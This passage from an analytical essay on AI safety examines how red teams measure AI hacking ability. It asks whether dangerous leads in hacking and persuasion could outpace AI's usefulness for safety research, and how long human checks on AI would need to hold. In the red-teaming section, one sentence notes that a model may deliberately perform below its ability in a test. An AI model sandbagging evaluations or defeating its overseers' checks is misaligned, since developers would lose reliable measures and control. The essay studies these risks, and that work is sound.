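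More seriously, these bounds apply only to the methods that the team tried. If Palisade had run its agent a thousand times on the challenges that required an outside connection, it would have estimated very precisely what the model could do with unsuitable software, but it still wouldn't have known what the model could do with suitable software.

A red team's failure to find an ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the team was likely to find it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has some dangerous ability. If the red team would find such an ability nine times out of ten, its failure lowers the chance to about 1%. If the team would find it half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. If none of the team's methods could bring out the ability, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many tests the team runs. In practice, nobody can say how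 good a red team is at finding abilities that no one has ever seen, so the developer can't tell how much a failed search should lower its estimate.

### What evaluators can answer

Evaluators can answer much of this by pointing out that an AI acting on its own can use only the strategies it comes up with. A red team therefore needs to elicit only what the model could manage unaided, not its full potential. That means giving the model an open goal, the tools and budget it would have in real use, and a result that somebody can score. The team can also train the model by reward on that result, which can bring out methods that no person had imagined, as it did in Go.

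Evaluators also don't have to wait for a complete demonstration. An attack on The Last Ones takes 32 steps. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, it finishes the whole attack only about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72%. A team that counts only finished attacks will see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, which it could have anticipated by counting completed steps.

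Irregular's tests of long attacks produced such a warning. Its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, an older OpenAI model, found that the model showed knowledge of the individual techniques but couldn't reliably put them in order and adapt them. Irregular added that different software and elicitation might be needed to find the model's upper limit. A second *Model Evaluation* found that the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, didn't complete any of the long scenarios either. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra then succeeded at least once in 9 of 10. The earlier results had shown which ability was missing, but nobody could have predicted from them when the jump would come.

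A developer can use evidence of this kind to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous without testing every possible attack. In 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about hacking. The argument is convincing when a model fails at simple tasks despite good tools and a generous budget, because a model that can't find a textbook flaw is very unlikely to be able to find exotic ones.

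The reply is weaker for misuse, because people will bring their own ideas to the model and may have years to do so. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects models as good at hacking as Astra to become available for anyone to download during 2027. Outsiders could then keep improving the surrounding software long after the red team wrote its report.

Red teaming also becomes less reliable as the AI gets better, even if no outsider is involved. A red team can easily match what a model could do unaided if the model gives up after an hour, but this is much harder if thousands of copies might work on a problem for months and share what they learn. A red team doesn't have the resources to reproduce that, and the evidence on budgets suggests that the most capable models gain the most from extra time. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability in a test.

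Training by reward strengthens only what somebody can score, so it has the same limit as grading. It should work well for break-ins. For persuasion, it can reward changing someone's mind within ten minutes, but it can hardly reward winning a reviewer's loyalty over a year. For arguments about safety, it would reward whatever convinces the graders, which is what the developer is worried about.

A more basic problem with trends is that the time horizon is measured in human working time. A task that a skilled team could not complete in any number of months therefore has no place on the scale. A trend can show a developer that its models are quickly approaching the limit of what people can do, but extending the trend line past that limit doesn't measure anything.

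Developers can take precautions against an ability before it is proven. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the Critical level. A developer could likewise assume that a model has a more extreme ability whenever the model passes all the related tests. The developer would then know that it needed stronger safeguards, but not how strong, because that depends on the full extent of the model's abilities.

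## Whether dangerous leads would come before general usefulness

Nobody can measure how far an AI's ability extends past the human range, but developers may not need to check an AI far beyond that range. They want AI to help make later systems safe, for example by finding better ways to train AI to have good aims or by securing the computers that AI runs on. If AI becomes good enough at this work while skilled people can still follow its hacking and resist its persuasion, human checks need to hold only until it has helped develop something better. If AI gains a dangerous lead in hacking and persuasion first, the checks will fail before it has provided that help.

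Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought developers could probably avoid relying on checks against a wildly superhuman AI. The case for expecting usefulness to come first has four premises:

1. A very useful AI need only match top experts, because it works fast and a developer can run many copies.
2. Skill in hacking and persuasion rises with general ability, so it won't run far ahead.
3. Developers don't need to train AI specifically in these skills.
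4. AI has roughly the same mix of strengths as people, so an AI that matches the best researchers won't be wildly superhuman at hacking.

OpenAI comes close to making this argument in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company is trying to automate AI research partly because the result could help solve alignment and build defences against more capable AI. But it warns that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It gives no probability for either outcome.

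### Whether matching the experts is enough

A thousand copies of a good safety researcher would be very useful, even if they only had ideas that a person could have had. AI companies already use AI on a larger scale than that. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

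OpenAI says that in September it reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that OpenAI's agents did in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and people still decided what to work on.

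Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude had reached at least the next level down, where it does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

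Both companies were measuring themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. The second model may make the same mistakes as the first about how much Claude contributed.

Even an accurate figure of 26% would not mean that research had sped up by a similar amount. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

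1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If it made 90% of the work twice as fast, research would go 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic gave an estimate in this range in August, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

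Human checking is part of the work that AI does not speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A developer under pressure to go faster will therefore be tempted to cut back on review, but the argument depends on review remaining effective during this period.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

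The best independent evidence on AI's usefulness in research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to the safety work that developers want AI to do. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built to handle.

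The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question they had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They started with ideas much like the original authors' ideas, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

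The experiments covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the new versions and may have preferred their own approaches. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. GPT-6 Astra came out later and might do better. Still, the results weaken the hope that a developer can make up for poor quality by running more copies, since copies that all give up on good ideas too early will all produce weak papers.

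An AI like this could still be very useful for safety by building monitoring tools, repeating other people's experiments and searching for flaws in a company's software. It may already be helping with safety problems that are mostly engineering. Other problems require someone to notice that a whole approach is wrong. An AI that matched top experts at this would be enough for those problems, but no one has shown that such an AI exists yet.

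### Hacking skill as a by-product

An AI that learns to write and repair software also learns much of what a hacker needs. Fixing a program and attacking it both require working out how it behaves in cases its author never considered. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees models' new hacking ability as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That is a news report's summary, and AISI may have put the point more cautiously.

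Test scores fit this view. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single index of general ability. Three of the models that AISI tested on its expert-level hacking tasks rank in the same order on those tasks as on the index.

| Model | Epoch's general index | Success on AISI's expert hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 52.4% |
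| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 71.4% |

Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the uncertainty in Epoch's figures is about as large as the differences between them. But if hacking skill were unrelated to general ability, we would have no reason to expect the two to rise together.

This supports the premise that hacking skill tracks general ability, but undermines the idea that developers can avoid training it. If hacking comes from coding, reasoning and autonomy, a developer can hold it back only by holding back the abilities that make AI useful. Leaving hacking exercises out of the training material might slow the skill's development somewhat, but would not remove it, because the model would still learn the general abilities it comes from.

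Developers also have good reason to train AI to hack, because defenders want the skill. Anthropic let a limited group of organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic as saying that within a few weeks the organisations found many thousands of flaws they estimated to be serious, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. Securing a developer's own computers is also part of making AI safe, so an AI that was poor at hacking would be less useful for safety.

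Persuasion seems to depend more on deliberate training. In a 2025 study in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models, Hackenburg and others found that training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. They concluded that this training and the choice of instructions mattered more than model size. A developer can therefore probably hold back some of a model's persuasive ability by not training for it. But another developer could train for it on purpose, so persuasion may not keep pace with general ability and could move ahead of it. Developers may also train it accidentally, since rewarding answers that users like can reward answers that are merely convincing.

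### Comparing the pace

If hacking skill only follows general ability, the two should also advance at a similar rate. Their rates are hard to compare because the usual measures have different units.

| What people measured | Pace |
|---|---|
| Length of AISI's hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time | Doubled every 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) |
| Length of METR's software tasks, also at 80% | Doubled every 4.2 months |
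| Epoch's general index | Rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Rose from under 1% to 26% in six months |

AISI calculated the software figure from METR's results. It is close to the hacking figure, as one would expect if the two skills had a common source. Epoch AI's index rises in a straight line while task lengths keep doubling, but general ability isn't necessarily falling behind. At these rates, the index rose about 5.5 points with each doubling in the length of hacking tasks, and the optimistic argument depends on a steady relationship of this kind.

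In the spring of 2026 the relationship may have broken. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did much better on AISI's hacking tasks than the trend for hacking predicted. But on Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scored 5.4 points higher than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released a little over four months earlier. That is about 15 points a year, almost exactly on trend. Software ability didn't show a comparable jump either, since including Mythos Preview shortened AISI's estimate of METR's doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

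Hacking ability may therefore have pulled ahead of general ability that spring. The evidence is thin, because neither AISI's tasks nor METR's were long enough to measure the newest models well. A real lead of a few months over the trend would be far from an extreme lead over skilled people, but it would show that hacking ability can improve at a different rate from other abilities.

Usefulness is harder to place on the same timeline. Anthropic's 26% share grew faster than anything else in the table, but a share can rise quickly when many tasks sit just below a threshold. If half of a company's tasks need an AI slightly better than the current one, a small improvement would move half of its work into the next category at once. METR warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people answer surveys about AI speed-ups poorly, so researchers' impressions of their own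 progress can't settle the matter. METR adds that AI could greatly speed up research well before it fully automates it. In that case, more dangerous models might arrive sooner, while people were still doing the work that requires judgement.

### An unfamiliar mix of strengths

The security company XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview, and they rated it excellent or good at detecting software flaws. They rated it mediocre at judging whether commands were safe to run, because it was "technically right, practically wrong", according to The Decoder. This gap would be unusual in a person, since someone who is world-class at finding flaws is usually at least competent at deciding which ones matter.

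Models' abilities are similarly uneven in biology. AISI reports that models score far higher on a set of biology questions than people with PhDs, who scored 38%. It adds that such knowledge is far from enough to match the support a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory. People tend to gain the knowledge and the practical skill in the same years of training, so a high score on the questions is much better evidence of practical skill in a person than in a model.

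Even specialists find this mix hard to predict. Before the experiments with the two research papers, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, which was, if anything, too high, since neither paper did.

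In these examples, AI seems strongest where success can be checked immediately with a computer or an answer key, and weakest where success depends on judgement. Training by reward would produce this pattern, because testers can score a break-in immediately but may have to wait a year to learn whether a research question was well chosen. AI may therefore improve more slowly at the work developers most need for safety than at the skill that most threatens their checks.

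This is a serious problem for the optimistic argument, but people may find ways to score research too. AI reviewers found many of the same faults in the agents' papers as the human experts did, and a model that could reliably tell good research from bad could supply the missing reward. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish that the AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

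An extreme lead in hacking may also require judgement that AI lacks. Finding thousands of familiar flaws takes speed and patience, but devising an attack that a skilled team couldn't understand after months of study might require inventing new concepts and recognising which are promising. Agents that abandon their best ideas after five hours are poorly equipped to do that. On Zero Energy, the models broke in by methods that people could follow. AI persuasion likewise looks strong mainly because AI writes more and faster. If extreme hacking and extreme persuasion depend on the same judgement as good research, general usefulness would still come first.

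### Why one strength would be enough

People who expect dangerous leads to come before general usefulness don't have to claim that AI will be wildly superhuman in general. An index of general ability averages over many skills, but a single skill can be enough to defeat a developer's checks. Suppose, for illustration, that hacking, persuasion and arguments about safety each had a 10% chance of running far ahead before AI became useful enough. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 27% (1 − 0.9³). The low chance of each failure is therefore less reassuring when there are many ways for the checks to fail.

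The lead could also appear suddenly. Epoch's record shows few jumps in general ability. OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record by about six points in December 2024, but from then until June 2026 no new record-holder led the last by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Progress in single skills has been much less smooth. GPT-5.5 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 on AISI's expert tasks, although it came out only seven weeks later and gained only about two points on the general index. Zero Energy produced an even sharper contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

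A developer can't avoid surprises by testing each new model only once. After testing the newer version of Mythos Preview, AISI warned that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. The developer would have to keep testing throughout training, and the AI would be running on the developer's own computers the whole time.

Jumps in test scores can exaggerate jumps in ability, as the arithmetic of multi-step attacks showed, but even a small gain in ability can be dangerous when checks fail at a threshold. If a computer's defences stop every attacker below a certain skill level, an attacker just below that level needs only a small gain to defeat them.

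### How long the checks would have to hold

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes useful enough for safety when it can do research that takes an expert a month, or about 160 hours. Suppose also that hacking becomes too dangerous to check when AI can do what a team of ten does in six months, or about 10,000 hours. The second task is about 62 times as long, or about six doublings. If AI starts out equally good at both skills, the time between the two points is six times the doubling time. If hacking is already two doublings ahead, the gap is only four doublings.

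| Time for task length to double | Interval if hacking and research are level | Interval if hacking is two doublings ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 48 months | 32 months |
| 4.7 months | 28 months | 19 months |
| 3 months | 18 months | 12 months |

These thresholds are guesses. The interval could be longer, because an AI that only matched the team of ten would not yet have an extreme lead over it. The interval could also shrink or disappear if usefulness came later, since an AI that could finish a month-long project might still lack the judgement to choose a good one. The calculation mainly shows that if progress goes twice as fast, people have half as long to turn AI's help into safer systems, even though the human part of that work doesn't speed up.

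A developer could lengthen the interval by pausing once its AI is useful and spending the time on safety, but its competitors would continue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the leading models of four companies were within 22 points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the first model to the fourth only about 53% of the time. In hacking, AISI found that a recent open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released during much of 2025. A developer that paused for a year could then find that models as capable as its own were available to everyone.

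According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would only change which company leads, and it wants a way for developers everywhere to slow down together and verify that others are doing so. Pachocki has also said he hopes the industry slows down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). People disagree about whether anyone should force developers to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation, and President Trump rejected new rules (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves.

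Restricting a single model can also leave the overall pace of work almost unchanged. In August 2026, OpenAI required its researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

AI that speeds up safety research will also speed up the rest of AI research, so the balance of effort between them matters too. Raj reports that in one week in July, safety accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's research computing, or about 12% counting only research that AI carried out. Anthropic points out that safety work can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing, so these shares probably understate the effort. But the optimistic argument assumes developers will use the interval to make later systems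 safe, and they could spend most of it building those systems sooner.
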